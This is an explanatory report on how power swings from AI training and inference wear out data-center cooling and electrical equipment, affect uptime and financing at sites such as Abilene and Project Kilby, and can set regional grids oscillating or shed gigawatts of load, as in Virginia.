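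Each stage smooths the swings in heat because metal and water take time to warm up. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) simulated a small plant with six racks and assumed it would take 12,000 joules to warm each rack by 1°C. If a rack's heat output fell by 10 kilowatts and the coolant kept flowing as before, the temperature would at first drop by about 0.8°C per second. A one-second pause in training would hardly matter to the pumps, but a ten-second stall could cool the rack by several degrees, and the simulated controller was designed to keep it within a 2°C band.

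The controller has to adjust the pumps or valves to stay within such a band. If it reacts late, it may cut the flow just as the GPUs start working again, then open the valves too far to compensate. A valve that moved every ten seconds would move more than 3 million times a year, which could wear its seals and motor. Moving it faster is also risky, because a valve that closes abruptly sends a pressure wave, known as water hammer, through the pipes.

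Modelon's *AI Liquid Cooling at System Scale*, a case study by a simulation-software company, compared a fast valve with a slow one under rapid changes in AI load. The fast valve kept the temperature of the coolant reaching the racks steadier and also benefited the chiller upstream. Steady loads are better for chillers because frequent stops and starts wear their compressors more. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) says in its magazine that AI's power fluctuations can stress cooling loops, coolant distribution units and a facility's water system. It adds that the distribution units use variable-speed drives to match their pumps to the load.

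Power swings also strain cooling equipment if they disturb the site's voltage. Most pumps, fans and compressors use induction motors, whose maximum torque falls with the square of the voltage. At 70% of normal voltage, a motor can produce only 49% of its normal maximum torque. If the load needs more than that, the motor slows down and draws more current, which lowers the voltage further. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* warns that this can make motors stall one after another. It also says that cooling demand lags behind computing demand, so the motors may be working hardest when a jump in computing has already lowered the voltage.

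Protective equipment disconnects a stalled motor before it burns out, and motor drives often shut down during a deep voltage dip. The chips then lose their cooling, even though the motor may survive. In the six-rack simulation, each rack would give off about 25 kilowatts if the plant carried 150. Without any cooling, a rack would warm by about 2°C per second, taking eight seconds to go from its target of 62°C to 78°C, where the GPUs start slowing down to prevent damage. Coolant left in the pipes would delay this somewhat. Restarting the motors also adds wear, because a motor connected directly to the supply draws several times its normal current as it starts.

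### What Google measured on its chips

The best published measurements of thermal swings come from the chips. Gan and Ranganathan measured temperature swings of about 20°C at the hottest spot on one of Google's TPUs during a realistic workload. Google then changed the software that prepares programs for the chip so that the chip's main computing blocks worked more evenly, which cut power swings by nearly half and reduced temperature swings to about 10°C.

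The concern was repeated expansion and contraction rather than overheating, since Google says the maximum temperature was well under control. Copper expands more than six times as much as silicon for the same rise in temperature. If a 30-millimetre-wide piece of each warmed by 20°C, the silicon would grow by about 1.6 micrometres and the copper by about 10. In a chip package, materials that expand by different amounts are bonded or pressed together, so they bend and pull at one another.

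Gan and Ranganathan list three possible effects. The package can warp. The properties of the thermal interface material, a soft layer that carries heat from the chip to its cooler, can change. Electromigration, in which current gradually moves metal atoms along a chip's wires, can interact with the temperature swings.

Engineers often estimate how many temperature cycles a joint can survive with the Coffin–Manson relation:

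cycles to failure = A ÷ (temperature swing)^q

A and q depend on the material. For soft solder, q is often about 2, so halving the temperature swing from 20°C to 10°C would quadruple the number of cycles before failure. The same kind of fatigue can crack a turbine shaft, but here the stress comes from heat. Google measured the strain on its chips but did not report how many had failed or how much longer they lasted with the new software.

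Liquid cooling may make a rack's temperatures steadier but its power swings larger. *Cooling Matters* (2025) compared servers with identical H100 GPUs and found lower, steadier temperatures with liquid cooling than with air. But Bizo points out that liquid cooling also removes much of the steady power that server fans use, and that cooler chips have more room to briefly exceed their power rating.

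### How strong is the evidence on cooling?

The evidence that power swings break cooling systems is weaker than the evidence about batteries. Malik lists cooling systems among the equipment that wears out early, but nobody in the article describes such a failure, even secondhand.

Data Center Post, a trade publication, says the heat patterns of AI workloads are speeding up wear in pumps, valves, gaskets and seals. It also says that dangerous near misses involving coolant distribution units often happen during commissioning and maintenance, when technicians are still learning to work with liquid cooling. An operator with a leaking seal would have to rule out a technician's mistake before blaming the workload.

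### Transformers, capacitors, breakers and connectors

Electrical equipment without moving parts can still wear out through heat and magnetic force, both of which rise with the square of the current. Bizo gives the example of a site whose load jumps from 45–50% of its design capacity to 80–85% within a second. A jump from 45% to 85% multiplies the force on a transformer's windings by about 3.6. However, designers make windings strong enough to withstand short circuits. A short circuit at ten times the rated current produces a hundred times the normal full-load force, so each swing below the transformer's rating adds little stress.

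The bigger danger is overload. Bizo estimates that a GB200 rack can jump from 60–70 kilowatts to more than 150, above its specified maximum of 132. If operators size their equipment close to the racks' rating, overloads could happen millions of times a year in the worst cases. Manufacturers test components for occasional overloads but not for ones this frequent. Bizo adds that parts heat up faster than they cool down, so heat can build up.

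A meter that shows average power can hide this. Suppose a rack spends three-quarters of its time at 150 kilowatts and the rest at 65. Its average is about 129 kilowatts, which appears safely below 132. But because heating depends on the square of the current, the cables that feed the rack produce about 3% more heat than they would at a steady 132 kilowatts, and 8% more than at a steady 129.

These overloads are estimates, and the power pattern Bizo published came from a calculation rather than a real cluster. Five large manufacturers, including Schneider Electric, Siemens and Eaton, told the Uptime Institute that modern equipment should handle AI's power swings as long as they stay within its rated load. The companies have an interest in reassuring customers, but their condition about rated load is consistent with the physics. Bizo concludes that 10–15% spare capacity should usually be enough.

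Some parts are more vulnerable than others:

| Part | How swings could wear it out | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Heat ages the insulation; changing forces can loosen windings | Windings and oil warm up slowly, so they mostly respond to average heating |
| Capacitor | Rapid charging and discharging heats it and dries out some types | Owners can replace it during maintenance |
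| Circuit breaker | Heat builds up at its terminals; an overload may trip it | Its contacts wear mainly when it opens, which normal swings don't make it do |
| Connector or busbar joint | Expansion and contraction loosen it, which raises its resistance | Thermal cameras can find hot joints during inspections |

Owners of uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) already expect to replace the capacitors, which 451 Research lists with fans and batteries as consumable parts in a document published by the UPS maker Eaton. According to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, rapid power swings can also stress transformers, UPS devices and power distribution units, and can trip protective equipment upstream.

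Connectors can fail when heat loosens them, because a loose connection gets even hotter. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* notes that high currents concentrate heat at connector contacts, solder joints and the ends of busbars, the thick metal bars that carry current through a data center. A joint with a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm gives off 50 watts at 1,000 amperes. If it loosens and its resistance doubles, it gives off 100 watts at the same current. The extra heat makes it expand more and may loosen it further.

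### Arc flash

A worn joint or cracked insulator can cause damage that costs much more than replacing the part. Jennifer Scanlon told Malik that cracks or wear can lead to arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors, and that these could damage AI chips.

Air normally insulates conductors from each other. If insulation cracks, a part comes loose or metal dust bridges the gap, a current can start to flow through the air and heat it until it becomes plasma, which conducts electricity well. This discharge, called an arc, sustains itself until a breaker cuts the supply or the gap becomes too wide. A 10-megawatt arc that lasts a tenth of a second releases a million joules, enough to vaporize metal and burst an equipment cabinet.

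An arc could damage the chips in several ways. The heat from an arc in or near a rack can destroy circuit boards, and vaporized copper can settle on nearby boards and short-circuit them. An arc further away can still cause a voltage surge or an abrupt loss of power. The power supplies and UPS should block most surges, so chips are safest from arcs upstream of that equipment.

The move to 800-volt direct current could make arcs harder to stop. A 60-hertz alternating current passes through zero 120 times a second, giving an arc repeated chances to go out. Direct current doesn't pass through zero, so the protective equipment has to force it down. Scanlon's warning is technically sound, but Malik's article doesn't describe an arc flash at any data center.

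## How much downtime and delay has resulted, and what does it cost?

Malik reported that equipment problems are already delaying some AI data centers or cutting into their operations. The article gives two examples. A person who helps finance data centers said some are running closer to 80% of the time than round the clock, but Malik gives no data to support that figure. A developer said a campus in West Texas will get its first power in 2028 instead of 2027, but the developers there are using the extra time for design, not repairs. Sites in Abilene, Texas, and northern Virginia have also had failures lasting about a day or longer, but press accounts cite winter weather and faulty equipment at Abilene and give no cause for the Virginia failure.

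### What could 80% uptime mean?

Malik's financing source said developers build data centers on the assumption that they will run around the clock, every day of the year, once they are online. If the sites that fall short don't improve, investors in certain projects could be affected within 12 to 24 months.

Engineers often describe uptime by its number of nines, so 99.9% is "three nines". The table shows how far 80% is from the levels developers plan for.

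| Uptime | Time lost in a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73 days | Malik's financing source, describing some existing sites |
| 99% | 3.7 days | Lower target for islanded sites, according to Holbrook and colleagues |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | Higher target for islanded sites |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | The higher target with a grid connection added |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | Microsoft's requirement in West Texas, according to Malik |

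A site at 80% uptime would lose 20 times as many hours as one that just reached 99%. Malik doesn't define uptime, so the figure could mean that whole data centers were down for 73 days a year, which customers would surely have noticed. It could also mean something milder, such as a site running all year with a fifth of its racks switched off.

The figure could even describe a site with fairly good generators. Suppose a data center needs seven turbines for full power, each turbine works 97% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that all seven are working at a given moment is:

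0.97⁷ = 0.81

This site would have full power only 81% of the time, although on average it would still have 97% of the power it needs. Spare turbines improve the result quickly:

| Turbines installed (seven needed) | Share of the time with full power |
|---|---|
| 7 | 81% |
| 8 | 97.8% |
| 9 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.985% |
| 11 | 99.999% |

Four spare turbines are enough for 99.999% availability only if the turbines fail independently. But power swings strain every generator on an islanded site at the same time, and an interruption in the gas supply can stop them all. An operator therefore can't reach that level just by buying more of the same machine.

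Someone who finances data centers may well see reports of their availability or revenue, but might not know why a site lost time. New sites also lose time to installation mistakes, software faults and late deliveries. Malik uses the 80% figure in a passage about power problems but doesn't say how much of the lost time came from power swings, how many sites the source was describing or how long they had been open.

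### The West Texas campus

The delayed campus is Project Kilby, in Reeves County, Texas. Joulent, a power-plant developer, is developing it in a 50-50 joint venture with Chevron, Latitude Media reported. Microsoft will buy the electricity for 20 years. The plant will have a capacity of 2.67 gigawatts, mostly from large GE Vernova gas turbines.

The schedule for Chevron's Texas data center power plant slipped in stages. Bloomberg's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025) reported in November 2025 that Chevron expected the plant to be operating in 2027 and planned to make its final investment decision in early 2026. By April 2026, the plant was expected to start "as early as late 2027", according to *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal* (Blum, 2026), and the companies said they had not settled any commercial terms. When Chevron (2026) announced the agreement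 with Microsoft on 22 June, it expected first power in 2028 and an investment decision by the end of 2026.

In the 6 August text, Chris James, Joulent's chief executive, told Malik that the date was later because the developers had added engineering time so that the campus could achieve the 99.999% reliability Microsoft required. The Carrier Management reprint of 13 August leaves out that requirement but still attributes the later date to extra engineering time. In a statement added to the reprint, James said developers should plan a data center and its power supply together because "the load, generation, storage, controls and grid connection all affect one another." He also said that the best projects would account for this early instead of trying to solve the problems after construction.

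Neither Chevron nor Microsoft confirmed this explanation in its statements about the project that summer. In Chevron's June announcement, Microsoft's Noelle Walsh said the company needed infrastructure that could "scale quickly and reliably", but the announcement doesn't mention a delay, power swings or a reliability target. Two days after Malik's article, Blum (2026) published *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil*, an interview with Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's new-energy business. It gives 2028 as the start, with capacity growing through 2031, but doesn't discuss why the date moved.

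Business reasons could also have contributed. The investment decision slipped from early 2026 to the end of the year, and a developer is unlikely to commit billions of dollars before it has a customer. In July, Joulent's chief financial officer, Brian Boland, told Latitude Media that the company still had to finish its construction contract, secure air permits and line up financing before it could break ground. These explanations are compatible, because a customer who asks for 99.999% uptime changes the design, which affects the contract and the cost. Holbrook and colleagues report that design and uptime questions are slowing some investment decisions across the industry.

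If the original plan was to start in late 2027, a start in early 2028 would be a delay of only a few months. The delay suggests that developers take the problem seriously, but it can't be evidence that equipment on the campus has failed, because Joulent had not yet broken ground in July. Kilby will at first depend on its own equipment. Boland said it would combine gas with batteries and eventually add a grid connection, partly for reliability, while Gustavson saw no urgency in joining the grid.

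Other delays at data centers with on-site power have more ordinary causes. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico was due to get its gas pipeline on 15 August 2026, but the pipeline company had not begun laying pipe by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. Permit problems led the developers of Jupiter and of a Nebius data center in New Jersey to replace their planned generators with fuel cells.

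### The outages at Abilene and in Virginia

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program to build very large data centers. Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The first two buildings opened about a year after construction began, but during their first winter the site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports this, citing The Information.

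Other outlets emphasize the weather. Tom's Hardware reported that winter conditions disrupted parts of the liquid-cooling system and took several buildings offline for days. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* also cites extreme winter weather. It says the Abilene campus had two buildings at the time, so "several buildings" may have meant the whole operating site.

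None of these accounts attributes the outage to power swings. The reference to power equipment leaves open whether swings weakened something before the cold arrived, but Cleanview mentions power fluctuations only as a challenge that Stargate's developers will have to manage. The outages may also have had business consequences. TechRadar says they damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, and in March 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene. But TechRadar also cites financing problems, power delays and changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts, and Microsoft later took the extra capacity.

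The Virginia site is a Vantage data center in Sterling, near Washington, DC. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* describes it as the first in the state to operate entirely off the grid. It has a capacity of 132 megawatts and runs mainly on gas turbines, with diesel generators for backup.

On 16 July 2026 the main supply failed, and the diesel generators ran for almost 24 hours. Williams (2026), in *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*, reports that Vantage confirmed a "power failure". The head of Virginia's environmental agency wrote that an emergency had taken the site's primary power source offline. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that the turbines were knocked offline. Neither article gives the cause.

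One neighbor of the generators measured 60 decibels at his property line, above the county's nighttime limit of 55, and left home because the fumes hurt his lungs. Smoke from Canadian wildfires had already made the area's air dangerous. The state agency said it had no authority to stop the generators during the emergency, and a county supervisor proposed looking for ways to regulate them.

The Virginia failure also shows why the definition of uptime matters. The turbines were down for about a day, or 0.3% of the year, which a lender tracking them would record as an outage. But the computers could keep running on diesel, so customers might not have noticed.

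Neither site comes close to explaining the 80% figure. If all of Abilene had gone offline for three days, it would still have been up for 99.2% of the year. It would have taken about 24 such outages to bring that down to 80%.

### What does a lost minute cost?

According to Malik, estimates of the revenue lost in an outage range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars per minute, depending on the facility and its work. Holbrook and colleagues provide a figure for the most valuable kind of site. They estimate that one gigawatt of computing capacity can bring in $100 billion a year from inference, at a gross margin of over 90%. For each minute, that is:

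$100 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes = about $190,000

This is near the top of Malik's range. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose $20 billion a year at 80% uptime, $1 billion at 99% and about $1 million at 99.999%.

But that revenue goes to the company that sells the model's answers, which may not own the building or the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion and its computing capacity at 824 megawatts as of November 2026. If its owners wrote off that cost evenly over five years, each idle minute would waste about $12,000. At SemiAnalysis' rate, the same minute would cost about $157,000 in lost inference revenue, or 13 times as much. How much each company loses depends on their contracts.

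The sites with the worst power swings aren't necessarily the ones that lose $190,000 a minute, because the largest swings come from training and the $100 billion comes from inference. A training cluster serves no customers, so an outage there delays a future model and forces the developer to repeat any work since the last checkpoint. That can be very expensive, but a per-minute revenue figure doesn't measure it.

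### Why an operator might accept the wear

The same figures can justify running equipment hard. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an islanded one-gigawatt site costs about $5 billion. At a 90% margin, 20 days of inference would pay that back. They argue that paying twice as much for a plant, or accepting 30% lower efficiency, makes sense if the site can open sooner.

Extra wear is cheap compared with delay. Suppose power swings cut the life of a $5 billion plant from 20 years to 10. Its cost, spread evenly over its life, would rise from $250 million to $500 million a year. The extra $250 million is less than one day of inference revenue. An operator who avoided the wear by waiting a year for a grid connection would give up $100 billion in revenue.

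Opening early can pay off even if the site is unreliable. If one site opens now and runs 80% of the time, and another opens a year later and runs 99.999% of the time, each will have earned about four years' worth of full-time revenue five years from now. Until then the early site is ahead, and its owners may have fixed some of the faults in the meantime.

SemiAnalysis sells research on this market and was an early supporter of on-site gas power, so its revenue estimate deserves some caution. But even if a gigawatt earned only a tenth as much, its revenue would still match the cost of the power plant in about six months.

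The argument is weaker when wear leads to downtime. Being down for an extra 5% of the year would cost a one-gigawatt site $5 billion, as much as the whole power plant. An operator who believes the $100 billion figure should therefore be willing both to run equipment hard and to spend heavily on spare machines and batteries.

Broken turbines are also hard to replace. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the first open manufacturing slots for new turbines are now after 2030. A buyer can pay to take over someone else's slot, and in one public deal the price was 16% above the original order, or 46% with all costs included. If a one-gigawatt site with seven turbines and no spares lost one for a year, it could lose a seventh of its revenue, or about $14 billion, which is far more than the price of the turbine.

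On-site power isn't always faster, either. Cleanview reports that a grid-powered Amazon site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much capacity. Crusoe planned to finish Abilene's third and fourth buildings that month, but they were not online in June. Crusoe's chief executive has said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's approach of failing and trying again "has definitely not been cheap".

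### What lenders, insurers and rating agencies have said

A data center can make a profit at 80% uptime and still get into trouble with its lenders. Suppose a project expects to earn $130 million a year after running costs and owes $100 million a year on its debt. If lost uptime cuts that income by a fifth, the project has $104 million left, barely enough for the debt payments. Running costs that don't fall during an outage could leave it with even less. This may be what Malik's financing source had in mind when warning about the next 12 to 24 months.

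Lenders try to limit this risk through contracts. Holbrook and colleagues say lenders want a long-term power agreement with a reliable customer and clear terms for the level of service. Companies such as VoltaGrid now sell electricity with guaranteed capacity and uptime, which moves some of the risk from the data center to the power supplier. Contracts for on-site power also tend to have more penalties for lateness and poor uptime than contracts with utilities. Partly for these reasons, Holbrook and colleagues think financing conditions are becoming more favorable to on-site power, even though they hear more talk of reliability problems.

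Christian Okoye, founder of the infrastructure risk analysis firm Occam Edge, is less optimistic. His firm tracks 12 projects, totaling 10.6 gigawatts, that use on-site generation as their main power supply. He told Axios that investors lack insight into how reliable off-grid data centers are and that power engineers worry the sites will miss their targets. Axios adds that this uncertainty could deter investors from backing such projects. Okoye compares them to the fiber-optic cables that telecom companies laid during the dotcom boom and then left unused.

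The rating agency S&P has downgraded Oracle's long-term credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk. An Axios article on off-grid data centers attributes the downgrade to Oracle's massive data-center spending, which includes on-site power. The article does not say that S&P cited outages or worn equipment.

Investors also worry about depreciation, the rate at which equipment loses value. Malik reports growing concern that AI facilities are depreciating much faster than their owners estimated, and says doubts about how long GPU racks will last have raised questions about the industry's profits. The life of the chips affects the accounts more than the life of the generators does. If Abilene's owners wrote off its $31.2 billion over four years instead of five, their yearly cost would rise by about $1.6 billion, more than six times the extra cost of halving the life of a $5 billion power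 plant.

Malik interviewed insurers too, but the article doesn't quote any of them or give figures for claims or premiums.

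## Can the swings destabilize the wider grid?

Sreemant Roy of Schneider Electric told Malik that fluctuating demand can destabilize the grid and damage equipment elsewhere on it. Simulations suggest this could happen, and utilities have measured oscillations from data centers. But the largest disturbances so far had a different cause. In July 2026, a fault on a power line led nearly four gigawatts of data centers in Virginia to switch to their own generators in under two minutes.

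Press coverage often treats these two problems as one, and sometimes adds a third, distortion of the grid's voltage. The three have different causes, so fixing one may not help with the others.

| Effect | What happens | Usual cause | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Demand rises and falls repeatedly | Training steps, or electronic controls that interact with the grid | From once every ten seconds to dozens of times a second |
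| Sudden loss of demand | Many sites leave the grid almost together | Protective equipment that reacts to abnormal voltage | Seconds to leave, minutes or hours to return |
| Waveform distortion | The voltage departs from a smooth wave | Electronics that draw current unevenly | Within every cycle of the alternating current |

### How a load can set a grid swinging

The generators on a large grid turn in step, but the lines between them act like springs. If the generators in one region get slightly ahead, more power flows out of that region, which slows them down. They then fall slightly behind, the extra flow reverses, and the two regions swing back and forth against each other. Engineers call this an inter-area oscillation. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, it typically happens at 0.1 to 1 hertz, so each swing takes between one and ten seconds, as many training steps do.

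On a stable grid, these oscillations die away. But even there, a load that rises and falls at the same frequency keeps adding energy, much as it does to a turbine shaft in resonance. The result is a forced oscillation, which lasts until its source stops or changes frequency.

Chaudhary and colleagues describe a 2019 event in which a steam turbine in Florida produced a 200-megawatt oscillation at 0.25 hertz. The oscillation was still 50 megawatts when it reached New England, more than a thousand miles away, and it lasted 18 minutes, or about 270 swings. No data center was involved, but the Eastern Interconnection, the grid shared by most of the eastern United States and Canada, has natural frequencies between 0.16 and 0.32 hertz, and a training job with four-second steps would push it at 0.25 hertz, as the turbine did.

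A megawatt of fluctuating load also does more harm in parts of the grid that swing a lot during an oscillation than in parts that hardly move. Power swings from several sites with the same step length can add up or partly cancel, depending on their timing. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) models both cases, along with the effects of grid strength and of the share of each step that GPUs spend computing.

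The risk may also change as the grid changes. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that some of the grid's natural frequencies are falling from 0.5–0.8 hertz toward 0.1–0.3 hertz, where the slower variations in AI workloads are strongest.

### How large a cluster can a grid tolerate?

Chaudhary and colleagues' paper, from June 2026, offers a way to answer this before a training job starts. They model a grid as two groups of generators joined by a power line, with the AI cluster in one of the groups. If the job's step frequency matches the grid's natural frequency, the grid's frequency near the cluster moves up and down by:

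frequency deviation = (B² × ΔP₁ × fₛ) ÷ (8π × E × ζ × fₖ)

ΔP₁ is the amplitude of the main wave in the cluster's demand, fₛ is the grid's 60 hertz frequency, fₖ is its natural frequency and ζ is the damping ratio. B is the share of the rotors' energy held by the generators in the other group. E combines the energy of both groups, so it is large only if both energies are large. An operator can solve the formula for the largest cluster that keeps the deviation below a chosen limit. The researchers chose 0.05 hertz, just inside a threshold that NERC uses for the Eastern Interconnection.

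They tested the method on a standard model of the New England grid with ten generators, one of which represents New York. The model's two regions naturally swing against each other at 0.6 hertz, so a job with 1.67-second steps would resonate with that swing. The table gives the results for H100s that compute for 80% of each step.

| Damping | Largest safe cluster at resonance | Deviation with 100,000 GPUs |
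|---|---|---|
| 3% | 66,900 GPUs | 0.075 hertz |
| 5% | 111,500 GPUs | 0.045 hertz |
| 10% | 222,900 GPUs | 0.022 hertz |

At the lowest damping, the 100,000-GPU cluster would exceed the limit less than ten seconds after the job began. The main wave in its power draw has an amplitude of only 25 megawatts, but resonance amplifies it to a 266-megawatt oscillation on the line between the regions. The cluster's whole power swing is about 1% of the model grid's load, small enough for ordinary planning studies to overlook. A job that spent equal time computing and waiting would strain the grid more, reducing the safe size to 39,300 GPUs.

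Lengthening each step from 1.67 to 2.5 seconds would shrink the deviation by a factor of 7.4, to about 0.01 hertz. Some longer steps would still be dangerous, though. Because demand jumps instead of rising smoothly, a job with 3.3-second steps also produces a wave at 0.6 hertz, the same frequency as 1.67-second steps. For the 100,000-GPU cluster at 3% damping, the dangerous step lengths are 1.61 to 1.72 seconds and 3.27 to 3.40 seconds.

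These figures assume the worst-case power swing described earlier, and the model includes only one natural frequency. The researchers checked the formula against a numerical simulation of the same two-region model, but not against data from a real facility.

The test grid is also small. Chaudhary and colleagues warn that the Eastern Interconnection's lower natural frequencies would cut the safe cluster size to about a third, but that holds only for a grid with as little stored energy as their New England model. The real interconnection has far more. The grid described earlier has 500 gigawatts of generators and an inertia constant of four seconds. If it consists of two equal regions with a natural frequency of 0.2 hertz and 3% damping, the formula gives a safe limit of about a million H100s, whose combined power swing would be roughly 670 megawatts.

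One site with swings of 500 megawatts, like the one Shannon Miller described, would stay under that limit, but two swinging in step would exceed it. A large grid can therefore handle today's swings with a lot of room to spare, but a few gigawatt-scale sites could reach the limit if their swings lined up with each other and with the grid's natural frequency. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* also finds that the match between the swings' frequency and the grid's matters most, and that low inertia and larger sites make the oscillations worse.

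### Slow oscillations measured in Virginia

The most detailed measurements come from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia's data centers. In July 2025, one of its transmission lines went out of service in an area with many data centers. Power on another line was swinging by 10 to 15 megawatts, and alarms warned that this second line was at 90% of its thermal limit. The operators suspected that the outage had made the grid unstable.

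Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, found a more ordinary explanation. The 0.4-hertz swings were part of the normal operation of a data center rated at 100 megawatts. They had been there before the outage, but became easy to see once the outage forced the area's whole supply through a single line.

The researchers then looked for an effect on the nearest power plant, which has four gas turbines and a capacity of 700 megawatts, and found none that mattered. The swing had spread across so many lines and transformers that only a tiny part reached any one machine. This is the best direct evidence on Roy's claim about equipment elsewhere on the grid, and it weighs against it. But it covers one site with fairly small swings on a well-connected network. A gigawatt-scale site close to a power plant could give a different result, particularly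 if its swings matched the natural frequency of a generator's shaft.

A year of records from the same data center also shows that the pattern can change quickly. In the summer of 2024 the main frequency was 0.7 hertz (a 1.4-second cycle). The 0.4-hertz pattern (2.5 seconds) appeared only about a year after the site opened, and the most common frequency over the whole period was 0.2 hertz (5 seconds). All three would fit AI training, though Mishra and colleagues do not identify the customer's workload. Because the frequency changes, a site like this could fail a resonance check that it had passed a month earlier.

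### Faster oscillations from electronic controls

Data centers can also cause sub-synchronous oscillations, which are faster than the ones between regions but still below the grid's own frequency. In a presentation for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Chatterjee (2026) says AI training may force oscillations at 5 to 59 hertz as well as at 0.1 to 1 hertz. The higher range includes the natural frequencies of many turbine shafts. In the best-documented cases, however, the oscillations came from interactions between a site's electronics and the grid, and could start without a training job.

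In one such case, in Texas in October 2024, the power drawn by a large electronic load began to oscillate after its demand had risen to about 330 megawatts over the previous week. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, then saw the load drop by about 300 megawatts in 24 seconds. In a test a week later, the oscillation reached 50 megawatts from peak to trough and stopped when the owner reduced the load, and a firmware upgrade eventually fixed the problem.

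Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads*, traced a likely mechanism. The power supplies in such a facility convert alternating current to direct current and try to hold the direct voltage steady:

1. If the computers need more power, the direct voltage sags, and the controller draws more current from the grid.
2. The extra current lowers the grid voltage at the site.
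3. Lower voltage means less power for the same current, so the controller draws still more.
4. Each correction arrives slightly late, and the controller overshoots first one way and then the other.

The strength of this feedback depends on the load's current and on the grid's reactance, which is its opposition to changes in alternating current:

feedback strength ∝ (grid reactance × load current)²

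Halving the current cuts the feedback to a quarter, which explains why the oscillation appeared only when demand was high. In the researchers' example, the oscillation continued when the squared term was 0.425 and died out when it was 0.1.

Fan and colleagues do not say whether the site was an AI data center. They call it a large electronic load, a category that also includes cryptocurrency mines, and their detailed simulation used a model of a mining machine. They warn that their explanation is specific to this event.

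Two other cases definitely involved data centers. Dominion found a 14.7-hertz oscillation that came from a data center's UPS systems and moved the voltage at a substation by 4% from peak to trough. It emerged when four nearby hydroelectric units reduced their output. At a Meta site, server power supplies caused an oscillation that Fan and colleagues date to 2017 and Shah to 2018. Shah says Meta resolved it in 2020 and now sets technical specifications for its equipment to prevent a repeat.

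Operators can easily misread oscillations this fast. The Texas oscillation first appeared to be at 7.5 hertz, but higher-resolution data showed it was at 23. A sensor that reports 30 times a second cannot correctly measure oscillations above 15 hertz, so it shows a 23-hertz oscillation as a 7-hertz one. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of limitation in the sensors that utilities commonly use. Recorders that capture the whole waveform cover a wider range of frequencies, but they are difficult to run continuously because they produce so much data.

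### The Virginia disconnections of 2024 and 2026

When a data center disconnects from the grid, its computers usually keep running on backup power, and customers may notice nothing. But the sudden loss of demand raises the grid's frequency. Voltage rises too, because lines carrying less current lose less voltage, and the equipment that was holding the voltage up under heavy load is still on.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Utilities set their lines to switch back on automatically after a fault because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear themselves. This fault didn't clear, and repeated automatic attempts to reconnect the line at both ends led to six faults in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Each lasted no more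 than 66 milliseconds, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

A UPS can cover a dip that short and then return its load to the grid. But the controls at many of the data centers also counted the dips. After three within a minute, they typically moved the site to backup power and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load dropped off the grid with it. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centers. The line's protection and the data centers' protection both worked as designed, but together they caused the loss.

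The larger event came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it on another 230-kilovolt line in the region. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented for PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, Wharton (2026) reported Dominion's preliminary finding that badly tightened bolts had apparently made the sleeve overheat. Protective equipment cleared each fault within two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, but the line again tried to reconnect several times.

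According to Dominion's log, the first loss, of 2,970 megawatts, came within half a minute of the fault. That raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage made another 1,099 megawatts of data centers disconnect. This second wave is more worrying because it means that one group of sites disconnecting can cause another to disconnect.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
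| Trigger | Failed lightning arrester | Conductor that came loose |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 megawatts | About 3,800 to 3,900 megawatts |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Voltage | Up to 7% above normal | High enough to disconnect more data centers |
| Recovery of the grid | Frequency back to normal in about 4 minutes | Supply and demand back within limits in 9 minutes |
| Return of the demand | Mostly after hours | Within 30 minutes |

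The two waves in 2026 add up to 4,069 megawatts, slightly more than the net loss that PJM and Dominion report. PJM's total load fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Much of the surplus flowed into neighboring grids while operators told power plants to produce less. Automatic equipment and operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise the voltage, and Dominion switched on reactors, which lower it.

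Northern Virginia is unusually exposed because its data centers are so close together. The two main groups, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have peaked at 4,248 and 2,186 megawatts respectively. The lost demand equaled 60% of those two peaks combined.

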